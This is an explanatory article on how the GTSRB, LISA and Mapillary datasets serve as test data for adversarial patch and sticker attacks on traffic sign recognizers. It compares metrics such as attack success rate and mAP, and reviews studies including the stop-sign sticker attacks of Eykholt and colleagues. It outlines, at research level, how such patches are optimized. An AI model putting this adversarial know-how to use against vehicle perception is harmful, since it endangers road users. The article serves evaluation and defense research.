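# GTSRB, LISA and Mapillary as test data for attacks on traffic sign recognition

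## What does a traffic sign recognizer do, and how is an attack on it scored?

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance technology. A camera behind the windshield films the road, and software finds and identifies the signs in the picture. The car can then show the speed limit on the dashboard or, if it is more automated, react to the sign by itself. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of such a system for at least 13 of them.

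Almost all of these systems now use neural networks, which learn what each sign looks like from many labeled pictures. An attacker can make a neural network give a wrong answer by computing a small change to a picture, or a sticker for an object in it. Researchers have tested such attacks on traffic signs since 2017, usually with pictures from a few public collections, including GTSRB (Germany), LISA (United States) and the Mapillary collections (worldwide). The success rates they report range from almost zero to 100%, partly because the attacks differ and partly because the researchers gave the models different pictures and counted errors differently.

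### Naming a sign and finding one

Traffic sign recognition involves two tasks, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) treats separately.

The simpler task is to name a sign that someone has already located. A classifier does this from a crop, the part of a street image cut out around one sign and usually resized to a fixed number of pixels. It computes a probability for every sign type it has learned and returns the most probable one. A plain classifier cannot answer "there is no sign here", so it returns a sign type even for a picture of a hedge.

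A detector gets the whole street scene, which may contain a dozen signs or none. A sign far down the road may be only ten or twenty pixels wide. For each sign it finds, the detector outputs a rectangular box, a type and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Besides getting the type wrong, it may miss a sign entirely, put the box in the wrong place, or report a sign where there is only a billboard.

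One network can both locate and name signs, but developers often split the two jobs. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019), in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, found in preliminary experiments that a single network did not perform acceptably. They suspected that many signs were too small, and that signs outside the 313 types they wanted to name dominated training. So they built a two-stage system. A detector with only one category, "traffic sign", draws the boxes. The software crops each box, and a separate small classifier names the sign in it. The classifier can also label a crop "other sign" or background, which gives it a chance to reject the detector's false alarms.

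Engineers still build recognizers with a detector followed by a classifier. The detector in *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) sorts signs into four broad groups, and a compact classifier then picks among 35 types. Its designers accept some errors in the broad group as long as the bounding box is in the right place. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the detector runs only once every few frames of video, a tracking program follows the boxes in between, and a classifier for 41 types receives a crop with some extra margin. The margin makes the classifier less sensitive to boxes that jitter from frame to frame.

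(The vocabulary holds a trap here. Computer vision researchers also speak of "two-stage detectors", of which Faster R-CNN is a common example. That is one detector, which first proposes regions of the picture and then examines them. YOLO, which skips the proposals, is a one-stage detector. Either kind can serve as the first half of a two-stage system.)

An attacker can make the detector miss the sign, so that no crop reaches the classifier, or make the classifier misname a sign the detector has found. Pavlitska and colleagues observed in 2023 that attacks on classifiers still dominated the literature, so most published tests did not require the system to find the sign.

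### The patch and the attacker

Most early attacks on image networks changed every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to notice, which is harder to do to a metal sign than to an image file. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) instead replaced one region of the image with a conspicuous pattern that anyone could print and place in front of a camera. In the paper's demonstration, a classifier labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

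They computed the sticker by repeated correction. The program pastes the current pattern onto a random photograph, at a random place, size and angle. It then works out, from the inside of the network, how to change each pixel of the pattern so that the probability of "toaster" goes up, makes a small change in that direction, and goes on to the next photograph. In symbols, they searched for the pattern *p* that maximizes the average of

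log Pr(toaster | photograph *x* with *p* pasted at location *l* under transformation *t*)

over many choices of *x*, *l* and *t*. Because of that averaging, the finished patch also works in scenes that played no part in making it.

The pattern in an attack on a traffic sign has to stay on the sign, because an attacker can't alter the sky behind it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) kept to this limit by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign to fool two small classifiers of their own, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN.

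A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, which is easier to achieve. When Eykholt and colleagues randomly varied the cropping of their photographs, their stickers made GTSRB-CNN give the intended wrong answer 60% of the time on average, and some wrong answer 100% of the time. An attack on a detector can also aim to make a real sign vanish from the output, which Wang and colleagues call hiding, or to make the detector report a sign that is not there, which they call appearing.

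Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including the numbers it learned in training, and can compute directly how each pixel of the patch affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and must either send the model pictures and adjust the patch according to its outputs, or compute the patch on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Researchers mostly test the white-box case. Eykholt and colleagues argued that defenders should prepare for the strongest attacker, and that someone could reconstruct a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering. Wang and colleagues, writing seven years later about cars on sale, knew of no generally effective way to reconstruct such a copy, so white-box results may assume more access than a real attacker would have.

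Patches also differ in how many images each one has to work on. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) mainly tested per-class patches, which use one pattern for all signs of a type, in *REAP*, a benchmark that simulates patches on real signs in Mapillary street scenes. They computed each patch from a few images (5 in one version of the benchmark, 50 in the other) and tested it on the remaining signs. A per-instance patch is made for a single image. It should do at least as well, but the attacker would have to know in advance the exact distance, angle and light in which the sign will appear, which is not possible on a road. Hingun and colleagues treat the per-instance score as an upper limit on what other attackers could achieve.

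### When does a sign count as recognized?

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong. A detector's boxes almost never match the annotator's boxes exactly, so researchers have to decide how much overlap counts as a hit. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. If the annotator's box around a sign is 40 by 40 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000 together, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box is 15 pixels off, the IoU drops to about 0.45. Ertler and colleagues require an IoU above 0.5, a common threshold, so the first box would count as a hit and the second as a miss.

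The other setting is the confidence threshold. Detectors produce many doubtful boxes, and researchers discard those that score below this threshold. If a patch lowers the confidence for a stop sign from 0.9 to 0.6, the attack fails with a threshold of 0.5 but succeeds with one of 0.7. Hingun and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best balance between missed signs and false boxes on pictures without patches. Other tests use quite different settings. *DisPatch* (2025), a study of defenses against appearing attacks, uses a rule from an older collection of photographed patches: an attack succeeds if the detector draws a wrong box with confidence over 0.3 and an IoU of just 0.1 with the patch.

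### Attack success rate and false negative rate

With those settings fixed, Hingun and colleagues count a sign as recognized if the detector finds it and gives it the right type. Their attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (signs recognized clean and lost under attack) / (signs recognized clean)

where "clean" means without the patch. Signs that the detector misses anyway drop out of the calculation, because the patch cannot take credit for them. Eykholt and colleagues apply the same rule to classifiers: a photograph of the stickered sign counts only if the classifier gets the clean sign right from the same distance and angle.

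The false negative rate (FNR) is plainer. It is the share of all signs that the detector misses or misnames, whatever the reason.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 signs, the detector recognizes 800 without the patch. With the patch on, it misses 240 of those 800 but recognizes 10 of the 200 it had missed. This can happen when a patch raises the detector's confidence in a sign just enough to pass the threshold.

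| | Recognized with patch | Missed or misnamed with patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized clean | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Missed or misnamed clean | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

The ASR is 240 out of 800, or 30%. The FNR under attack is 430 out of 1,000, or 43%.

The 30% ASR and the 43% FNR describe the same attack, so finding the first number in one study and the second in another would not show that the second attack is stronger. The FNR divides by all the signs and includes 190 failures that would have happened without the patch. A weak detector makes the gap wider. If it misses 43% of clean signs and the patch does nothing, the FNR under attack is still 43% and the ASR is zero. The fair comparison for an attacked FNR is the clean FNR of the same detector on the same signs, which is 20% in the example. The patch raised it by 23 percentage points, a third number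 that a study could report for this test.

The numbers do fit together:

attacked FNR = clean FNR + ASR × (1 − clean FNR) − share of signs newly found

or 20% + 30% × 80% − 1% = 43%. So it is possible to convert one into the other, but only if the study also gives the clean FNR and the number of newly found signs. The published figures behave in much the same way. On the simpler version of REAP, with a 10-by-10-inch patch, Hingun and colleagues report for Faster R-CNN a clean FNR of 20.2%, an attacked FNR of 50.5% and an ASR of 39.2%. (These are averages over eleven groups of signs, so the equation holds only roughly for them.)

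Papers that report an "ASR" do not all use the same formula, either. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, a study of pedestrian detection, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it as one minus the share of ground-truth objects that the detector still finds. If the ground truth is what human annotators marked, this is the FNR, and the example scores 43%. But they also note that attack studies use the detector's own clean output as the ground truth. In that case, only the 800 signs detected before the attack count, and the score is again 30%. It is therefore worth checking the denominator before comparing two ASRs.

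Even a carefully defined ASR includes failures that any sticker would cause by covering part of the sign. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which is about detecting people, excludes these failures by first testing a plain gray patch and then scoring the attack only on pictures where detection still works. Suppose a gray square makes the recognizer fail on 60 of the 800 signs in the example, all of them among the 240 it fails on with the real patch. The pattern is then responsible for 180 failures on the remaining 740 signs, and the ASR falls from 30% to about 24%.

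### Mean average precision

Since ASR and FNR both depend on the thresholds, Hingun and colleagues also report mean average precision (mAP), which avoids picking a single confidence threshold. To compute the average precision for one sign type, an evaluator sorts all the detector's boxes of that type from most to least confident and goes down the list, noting at each box the precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and the recall (the share of the real signs found so far). If the pictures contain four yield signs and the detector draws four boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are right, recall rises to 25%, 50% and then 75%, and precision at those points is 100%, 100% and 75%. The average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The fourth sign, which the detector never found, adds nothing.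 The mAP is the mean over all sign types. The best two-stage system of Ertler and colleagues reached 83.4 out of 100 over their 313 types.

A strong attack lowers mAP and raises ASR. But mAP also falls when the detector draws extra boxes, and a patch can cause many of these without hiding anything. Cao and colleagues show pictures in which mAP drops almost to zero although the detector still puts some box on every person. They would count an attack as successful only if no box touches the pedestrian. That makes sense for pedestrians, because a car should brake even if the box is badly drawn. It would not work for traffic signs, because a perfectly placed box labeled with the wrong speed limit is still a failure.

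Results can differ widely even when the formula is the same. Hingun and colleagues used one method to compute 10-by-10-inch patches against the same Faster R-CNN detector in two settings, and set the thresholds so that the detector missed about as many clean signs in both. On drawn octagonal signs, the shape of a stop sign, pasted onto background photographs, the ASR was 97.5%. On real octagonal signs in Mapillary street scenes, it was 27.7%. For circular signs, the two figures were 98.8% and 26.2%. The patches were not identical, because each setting supplied its own pictures for computing them. Still, if a change of pictures can turn a nearly certain attack into one that fails on most signs, we need to know what each dataset measures before comparing results.

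## How were the GTSRB, LISA and Mapillary datasets made, and what do they contain?

### GTSRB: thirty pictures of each sign

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) was made from about ten hours of video. Researchers from the Ruhr University in Bochum recorded it at 25 frames per second while driving on various types of German roads by day in March, October and November 2010. They labeled the signs in this footage and obtained 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs of 70 types (Stallkamp, Schlipsing et al., *Man vs. Computer*, 2012).

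Many of these images were nearly identical. As the car approaches a sign, the camera takes a whole series of pictures of it, which the researchers call a track. A slow car produces a longer track than a fast one. The tracks ranged from about 5 to about 250 images, or from a fifth of a second to ten seconds of film. The researchers thinned out the collection with three rules:

1. Drop every track with fewer than 30 images.
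2. Drop every sign type with fewer than 9 tracks.
3. From each remaining track, keep 30 images at equal intervals.

This left 51,840 images of 43 types of sign. Each track has 30 images and each physical sign has only one track, so the images show 1,728 physical signs.

The third rule, which keeps thirty evenly spaced images of each sign, gives every sign the same weight and still covers the car's whole approach. If the researchers had kept every image, the signs that drivers pass slowly, such as stop signs, yield signs and low speed limits, would have been overrepresented. A stop sign with 240 images would have counted six times as much as a highway sign with 40. Keeping only one image per sign would have lost variety, because a distant sign covers only a few pixels, a close one is often blurred by the car's motion, and the light and viewing angle change along the way.

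The minimum of 30 images per track excluded tracks shorter than 1.2 seconds, so signs that the car passed very quickly, or that something hid for most of the approach, are probably underrepresented. The minimum for each sign type removed 27 of the 70 original types. Every remaining type has at least 270 images, but the classes are still uneven, and speed limits make up a third of the dataset.

Stallkamp and colleagues then split the images at random into a training set (50%), a validation set (25%) and a test set (25%), but kept the proportions of sign types the same in each set and put all 30 images of a physical sign into the same set. If images of the same sign were spread across sets, a classifier could be tested on an image almost identical to one it was trained on, inflating its score.

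The validation set later became part of the training set, which now has 39,210 images, grouped by track. The test set has 12,630 images of only 421 different signs, so a margin of error that treats the images as independent is too narrow. The organizers shuffled the test set so that contestants couldn't use one image of a sign to guess the sign type in the next.

### Is the sign always in the middle?

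The signs in GTSRB range from 15 by 15 to 222 by 193 pixels, and most are near the small end. Each image also includes a 10% margin around the sign (at least 5 pixels), which the researchers added for methods that look for the sign's edges.

Signs are not always exactly in the center of their images. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which publishes the dataset, warns about this on its download page. If a sign was close to the border of the original camera picture, there was not enough picture on that side for a full margin. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp and colleagues also mention two test images in which the sign is off-center because the annotator drew the box inaccurately.

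The institute supplies the coordinates of the box around each sign, so users can cut off the margin. In a contest the researchers held in 2011, the winning team cut off the margin and scaled each sign to 48 by 48 pixels. A team from New York University kept the margin and scaled the images to 32 by 32. Scaling to a square can also distort the sign, because the original images are not always square. Two classifiers trained on GTSRB may therefore receive different pictures of the same sign.

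### The contest between people and networks

The contest had two stages, and more than 20 teams took part in the first, which ran online. In *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011), Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues admit to a flaw in their rules. At first they did not limit the number of entries, and a few teams submitted many slightly different versions of their programs. By keeping whichever version scored best, a team could tune its program to these particular test images. The organizers introduced a limit of ten entries during the contest, and they had already held back a fresh test set for the second stage.

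Researchers usually quote the results of that second stage, which took place at a conference on neural networks. A team from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, won with a committee of convolutional networks (networks that search an image for small patterns). The committee correctly identified 99.46% of the 12,630 test images. The New York team's single network reached 98.31%. A random forest of 500 decision trees, which vote on the answer, reached 96.14%, and a much simpler linear method reached 95.68%.

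For comparison, Stallkamp and colleagues asked 32 people to identify the signs in about 400 test images each. They could view each image at its original size, enlarged, or enlarged with more contrast, and they answered by clicking on the matching sign type. On average they got 98.84% right. Some people may have received harder images than others, so the researchers then gave eight people the same 500 images and had the one who did best identify the signs in the entire test set over several sessions. That person got 99.22% right.

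The committee misclassified about 68 images and the best person about 99. The committee's lead is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but it is only about 30 images, the length of one track, so one badly lit sign could noticeably change it. One such sign, a yellow diamond that gives drivers the right of way, accounts for more than 15% of the committee's errors. In half of its images, it was so overexposed that most of the yellow was gone.

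People had outscored the best program in the first stage, where 36 people averaged 99.81% on the test set and the program got 98.98%. Neither experiment resembled driving, where people see a sign from several distances and know what kind of road they are on. The contest showed that the best networks were about as good as people at naming cropped signs, and it is hard to conclude more than that from a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point.

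People and programs made different mistakes. More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed limits, usually in images so small that the digits ran together. That person made no mistakes on signs larger than 45 pixels. The programs also did worst on the smallest images, but their accuracy fell somewhat on very large ones too, possibly because a sign close to a moving car is often blurred or appears twice. The linear method in particular often mistook other round signs for speed limits, which the researchers attributed to the large share of speed limits in the dataset.

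After 2011, even a perfect classifier could improve on the GTSRB winner by only about half a percentage point. In *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images*, Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues (2013) wrote that one might consider sign classification solved, provided the sign had already been located perfectly. For the task of locating signs, they published GTSDB, a set of 900 full street scenes from around Bochum containing 1,206 signs.

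A good GTSRB classifier gets almost every clean image right, so its attack success rate is almost the same as its error rate under attack. This is convenient for people who study attacks, but it does not hold for the other datasets, where recognizers often fail even on clean images.

### LISA: American signs in video frames

German and American signs look quite different, apart from a few such as the stop sign. Most attack studies on American signs use LISA, a dataset from the Laboratory for Intelligent and Safe Automobiles at the University of California, San Diego. It contains 7,855 annotations of 47 sign types on 6,610 video frames. Each annotation gives the sign's type, position and size, whether something partly hides it, and whether it stands on a side road.

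LISA consists of full frames, each showing a stretch of road with usually one or two marked signs. Researchers who run attack studies crop the signs from these frames themselves. The laboratory provides a program for this, but each group decides how much margin to leave, what size to scale the crops to, and which sign types to keep. Two groups that report results "on LISA" may therefore have tested different pictures, whereas GTSRB users all start from the same 51,840 crops. The laboratory's description of the dataset mentions no standard split into training and test images. *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, a 2025 study of LISA classifiers, made its own split and kept the proportions of sign types the same in both parts. Matching the proportions does not by itself prevent frames of the same physical sign from ending up in both parts.

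The picture quality varies more than in GTSRB. The frames come from several cameras and measure between 640 by 480 and 1024 by 522 pixels. The smallest signs are 6 by 6 pixels, too few to show a readable number, and the largest are 167 by 168. Some frames are in color and others are gray. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014), in *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads*, needed color for their detector and could use only 3,156 of the annotations, or 40%. (They also count 49 sign types in the dataset instead of 47, without explaining the difference.)

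LISA has far more images of some sign types than of others. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports 1,821 images of stop signs and two of the 55 mph speed limit. Stop signs make up 23% of all annotations, so a program that always answered "stop" would be right almost a quarter of the time. Two images, one for training and one for testing, are hardly enough to learn or measure anything. Other types are also scarce, and the same paper reports 24 images each for "curve left" and "turn right", and 13 for "intersection".

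Researchers have handled LISA's rare sign types in different ways. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) notes that earlier work often kept only the 16 most common types. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* added the GTSRB training images, merged the German and American stop signs into one class, and put the yellow American warning signs into another, which resulted in 45 classes, many of them German. An accuracy figure for LISA therefore means little unless we know which types the classifier had to tell apart.

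In 2014, Møgelmose and colleagues introduced an extension with 1,326 more annotations of 15 sign types, on 1,445 high-resolution color images. They trained a detector on the color part of the original dataset and tested it on the extension. It found 93.6% of the stop signs and 89.2% of the yellow warning signs, with about one false alarm in every eleven frames for each group. But it found only 47.7% of the speed limit signs and raised 1.64 false alarms per frame. American speed limit signs are white rectangles with black text, so their shape and color don't distinguish them from many other objects along a road. The method dates from before neural networks became standard for detection, so these rates are a poor guide to current detectors, but they show that results can depend heavily on the choice of sign. Many attack studies test only stop signs, which are among the easiest American signs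 to detect.

In the extension's video sequences, the detector found 77 stop signs 682 times and 62 warning signs 597 times, or about nine times per sign. This gives an idea of how often the same sign appears in this kind of footage. The original dataset also contains repeated views, but unlike GTSRB, it does not have a fixed number per sign.

### MTSD: choosing photographs from around the world

The researchers in Bochum and San Diego could include only signs that their cars passed. Mapillary, a platform where volunteers upload street photographs, had to select from a much larger collection. The platform held more than 570 million images when it released the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD) in 2019.

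Ertler and colleagues allotted 20% of the photographs each to North America, Europe and Asia, 15% each to South America and Oceania, and 10% to Africa. Within each region, a country's share depended on its population and on how many photographs volunteers had uploaded there. To cover both towns and countryside, the researchers divided each country's photographs into groups by location and drew at random from every group. They favored photographs in which Mapillary's software had already found a sign, and included a range of resolutions, camera brands and kinds of scenes. They also required a minimum distance between the chosen photographs so that the same sign would not appear repeatedly.

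Mapillary is much more varied than either of the older datasets. Its photographs come from cameras by more than 200 manufacturers and range from 1 to over 16 megapixels. Volunteers took them from roads and sidewalks in sun, rain, snow and fog, some at night. All GTSRB images, by comparison, were taken in daylight with one camera in one country.

Fifteen trained annotators worked through the photographs in three steps. They first removed unsuitable ones, such as those that were extremely blurry or taken away from the street. Next they drew a box around every sign whose shorter side was larger than 10 pixels. Software had already suggested boxes, but the annotators corrected these and added an average of more than two missing signs per photograph. Without these additions, the dataset would have contained only signs that are easy for software to find.

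Naming the signs was the hardest step, because no complete list of the world's traffic signs exists. The researchers collected thousands of drawings of signs from Wikimedia Commons, a free image library. A small neural network sorted the drawings by their similarity to the sign in the photograph, and the annotator picked the one that matched. The researchers then put together 313 sign types from the drawings that annotators had picked. Signs with the same meaning but a clearly different design count as different types. A classifier trained on MTSD therefore learns to recognize designs, and confusing two versions of the same warning counts as an error even if the difference doesn't matter to a driver.

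A second annotator checked the boxes in 5,000 photographs with about 26,000 signs. The first annotators had missed 0.89% of the signs, most of them very small, and 2.45% of their boxes did not contain a sign. The naming step would have removed some of those false boxes anyway.

### Most of the boxes have no sign type

MTSD has 52,453 fully annotated photographs with 257,543 boxes, but only 82,724 of the boxes, or 32%, are labelled with one of the 313 types. The annotators marked another 85,122 as "ambiguous" because the sign was too small, too blurry or too hidden to identify. The remaining 89,697 include direction signs, information signs, signs for which the annotators found no drawing, and signs whose drawing is not among the 313 types.

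GTSRB has no equivalent of MTSD's ambiguous group, even though some of its signs are just 15 pixels wide. The Bochum researchers labeled signs in video, so they could identify a sign once the car got closer and give the same name to the earlier, blurry images. MTSD's annotators worked from single photographs, so the smallest and worst-lit signs often have a box but no name. A researcher can test whether a patch hides such a sign from a detector, but not whether it makes a classifier give the wrong type, because nobody knows the right one.

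The photographs are divided into 36,589 for training, 5,320 for validation and 10,544 for testing, with similar proportions of sign types in each part. Mapillary keeps the test annotations secret so that nobody can tune a model to them. People outside the company who want to score an attack on a detector themselves therefore have to use the training and validation photographs, which contain 66,138 signs labelled with a type.

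A second, partly annotated set contains 47,547 photographs, all taken near training photographs and often showing the same signs from other positions. Software calculated where each camera had stood, matched the signs between photographs, and copied 87,358 labels from the annotated photographs to these. This provides more training images of rare signs, but some signs in the set have no box, and an automatic score would count a correct detection of one of them as a false alarm. The set also includes the kind of repeated views that the minimum distance was meant to avoid.

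Some studies may give different figures because Ertler and colleagues expanded the dataset for the version they presented at a conference in 2020. That version has 400 sign types, more than 88,000 signs with a type, and 53,377 partly annotated photographs. The fully annotated photographs stayed the same.

### How well do detectors do on MTSD without an attack?

Ertler and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN detector to find signs without naming them. The detector was built on ResNet50, a 50-layer network, and reached an average precision (AP) of 87.3 out of 100 on photographs scaled down to at most 4,000 pixels on the longer side. AP rose with the size of the sign, from 73.0 for signs smaller in area than 32 by 32 pixels to 93.6 for those larger than 96 by 96 pixels.

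When the researchers limited the photographs to 2,048 pixels instead, the AP for small signs dropped to 52.3, while that for large signs rose slightly to 94.7. A sign 24 pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel photograph shrinks to about 12 pixels, which may be too small to detect. In studies that shrink photographs to save computing time, the detector can therefore miss many distant signs even without an attack.

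Two-thirds of the boxes fell outside the 313 types, so a single network for both jobs would have trained mostly on "other sign". Using a separate classifier avoided this because the researchers could choose its training crops. For each training step, they picked 128 sign types at random, took three examples of each, and added 128 background crops, so rare types came up as often as common ones. Had they drawn crops at random from the whole collection, most would have shown common signs, and the classifier could have ignored the rare ones with little effect on its overall error. But if a type has only ten examples, the same ten are still used over and over, and the classifier may learn those particular pictures instead of the sign in general.

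The best two-stage system, which reached an mAP of 83.4, used a deeper network with 101 layers. Ertler and colleagues report 81.8 for the 2020 version with 400 types. These numbers aren't comparable with the 99.46% from GTSRB, so they don't show that recognizers got worse. The GTSRB winner received crops that each contained a sign and chose among 43 types. The MTSD system had to find the signs first, in pictures from all over the world, and then choose among several times as many types. The GTSRB score is also the share of images with the right answer, not an mAP.

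### Vistas: outlines without sign types

Mapillary had already published another dataset, Mapillary Vistas, in 2017. It was meant for teaching computers to understand whole street scenes, and its annotators outlined objects pixel by pixel. Ertler and colleagues count 174,541 traffic signs in its 20,000 public images, which also come from all over the world. Vistas labels each sign only as front or back. A stop sign and a no-parking sign seen from the front have the same label, so researchers cannot use the dataset to test whether a recognizer confuses them.

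An outline contains more information than a box. The box around a tilted or diamond-shaped sign includes a good deal of background, while the outline shows which pixels belong to the sign and how it is turned. This helps anyone who wants to place a simulated patch on the sign. Hingun and colleagues built REAP on Vistas and added the missing sign types themselves.

Ertler and colleagues turned the outlines of sign fronts into boxes by taking each outline's leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points. They warn that a box can be inaccurate if something hides part of the sign. They then trained the same kind of ResNet50 detector on Vistas. At 4,000 pixels, it reached an AP of 72.9, compared with about 87 on MTSD, and only 46.6 for small signs. Training the detector on MTSD first and then on Vistas raised the AP to 76.3 overall and 51.0 for small signs. Even so, a Vistas detector misses many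 small signs in clean pictures.

The table below compares the datasets, using the 2019 figures for MTSD. The information on repeated views in LISA and Vistas comes from a similar comparison by Ertler and colleagues.

| Dataset | Region | Images | Classes | Annotated signs | Repeated views of the same sign? | Full scene or crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 51,840 | 43 | 51,840 images of 1,728 physical signs | Yes, 30 per sign | Crop |
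| GTSDB | Germany | 900 | 43 | 1,206 | Rarely | Full scene |
| LISA, original | United States | 6,610 | 47 | 7,855 | Yes, number varies | Full scene |
| LISA, extension | United States | 1,445 | 15 | 1,326 | Yes, number varies | Full scene |
| MTSD, fully annotated | Worldwide | 52,453 | 313 | 257,543, of which 82,724 have a type | No | Full scene |
| MTSD, partly annotated | Worldwide | 47,547 | 313 | 87,358 | Yes, of signs in the training set | Full scene |
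| Vistas | Worldwide | 20,000 | 2 (front and back) | 174,541 | No | Full scene, with outlines |

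## How have attack studies used GTSRB and LISA?

In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues knew of no standard way to test stickers on real traffic signs, so they developed their own procedure. Other researchers have reused parts of it ever since, including the two classifiers, the shortened list of American signs and the stop sign as the target.

### LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN

LISA-CNN is a small network with three convolutional layers and a final layer that scores each sign type. Its design comes from Cleverhans, an open-source library for research on attacks. Eykholt and colleagues trained the network on only the 17 of LISA's 47 sign types that had the most training images, because the others had too few. It correctly identified 91% of the LISA test images.

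For GTSRB-CNN, the researchers used a publicly available network whose design was known to work well on traffic signs. They had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the training, validation and test sets with American ones from LISA. GTSRB-CNN therefore classifies 42 German sign types and one American. It classified 95.7% of this mixed test set correctly, and 99.4% of 181 stop sign photographs that the researchers had taken themselves.

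That isn't especially accurate, even by 2011 standards. The simple linear method in the GTSRB contest reached 95.68%, although on a test set with German stop signs.

### What do the 100% and the 84.8% count?

The study's best-known result is that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made LISA-CNN classify it as "speed limit 45" in all 15 lab images. The researchers took each image from a different position, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. The margin was narrow in some images. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

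Other attacks in the same 15 positions succeeded less often. Stickers that looked like graffiti of the words "love" and "hate" worked in 10 of the 15 photographs. On a right-turn sign, a printed poster that altered only the arrow made LISA-CNN classify the sign as a stop sign in 11. Stickers computed separately for GTSRB-CNN made that model classify the stop sign as "speed limit 80" in 12, the 80% that the paper reports.

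To get the 84.8% figure, the researchers filmed the stickered sign with a smartphone mounted in a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving toward it at up to 20 mph. They tested every tenth frame. LISA-CNN classified the sign as "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of these frames, and the attack on GTSRB-CNN, which used different stickers, succeeded in 87.5%. At a steady 20 mph, the approach takes about nine seconds, so a camera recording 30 frames per second would provide only about 26 frames to classify. A slower drive would provide more, but they would all show the same sign.

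Eykholt and colleagues counted misclassified frames because they expected a car to classify a frame every so often and go with the majority, so an attack that succeeded on most frames would also make the majority result wrong. By that reasoning, though, the whole drive produces one wrong decision about one sign. The share of misclassified frames shows how reliably this set of stickers worked during this drive, but not how often stickers would work on other stop signs in other streets.

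The researchers also cropped every photograph by hand to match the pictures used to compute the stickers. When a program cropped the photographs at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the stickers made LISA-CNN give the intended answer only 70% of the time on average, and any wrong answer 90% of the time.

### Sixteen sign types and forty stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues wanted to show that an attack was possible, and a single sign is enough for that. Two years later, *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) used the same setup to measure how well a defense works, for which a single sign may not be enough.

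They used the LISA-CNN design but chose different sign types. To avoid rare signs and extremely blurry pictures, they picked the 16 types with the "best quality", which gave them 3,509 training images and 1,148 validation images, all scaled to 32 by 32 pixels. Their classifier got 98.69% of the validation images right, compared with the 91% that Eykholt and colleagues had reported for the same design. The training settings may explain some of the difference, but removing the blurriest signs also makes a classifier look better.

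For the sticker attack, Wu and colleagues used only the 40 stop signs among the validation images, all of which the clean classifier recognized. They computed the colors inside a sticker-shaped area of each image and did not print any stickers. They counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had required a specific wrong answer.

Adversarial training, the standard defense, helped little, and even its best version recognized fewer than half of the stop signs under the stronger attacks. Another known method, which classifies many copies of the picture with random noise added and takes the most common answer, recognized slightly more than 60%. Wu and colleagues then trained a classifier on pictures partly covered by a small rectangle with a computed pattern. It recognized over 90% of the stop signs when the program tried every position for the rectangle during training,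 and about 85% when it used a shortcut.

With 40 images, each stop sign counts for 2.5 percentage points. The new defense classified at least 16 more signs correctly than adversarial training did, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The shortcut reduced the number classified correctly by only about two, so a larger test would be needed to tell whether it made the classifier weaker.

Wu and colleagues argued that their simulation was, if anything, harder on the defense than a real attack, because real stickers, unlike simulated ones, have to still work after printing and from many angles. A classifier that withstands the simulation should therefore do at least as well against real stickers.

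### Does the attack work on other signs?

Zhao and Stamm (2021) trusted simulations less in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*. A photograph of a sticker also shows the effects of lighting, the sign's curved surface, poor focus and sensor noise, and they found that defenses behaved very differently on photographs than on simulated stickers. So they bought six American road signs: stop, yield, pedestrian crossing, signal ahead, and speed limits of 25 and 45 mph.

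First they photographed each clean sign from 11 angles and gave the 66 photographs to the LISA-CNN that Eykholt and colleagues had trained. It named all of them correctly. This 100% doesn't contradict the original 91%, because the two tests used different pictures. The older figure comes from video frames of all 17 sign types, while the newer one comes from good photographs of six signs that the researchers owned. (Zhao and Stamm mention 17 sign types in one place and 16 in another, and their table lists 16.)

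Next they computed stickers to turn each of the six signs into each of the 15 other types, projected the design onto the sign to see where the stickers should go, and photographed each result once from the front. The classifier gave the intended wrong answer for 86 of the 90 photographs (95.6%) and a different wrong answer for the other four.

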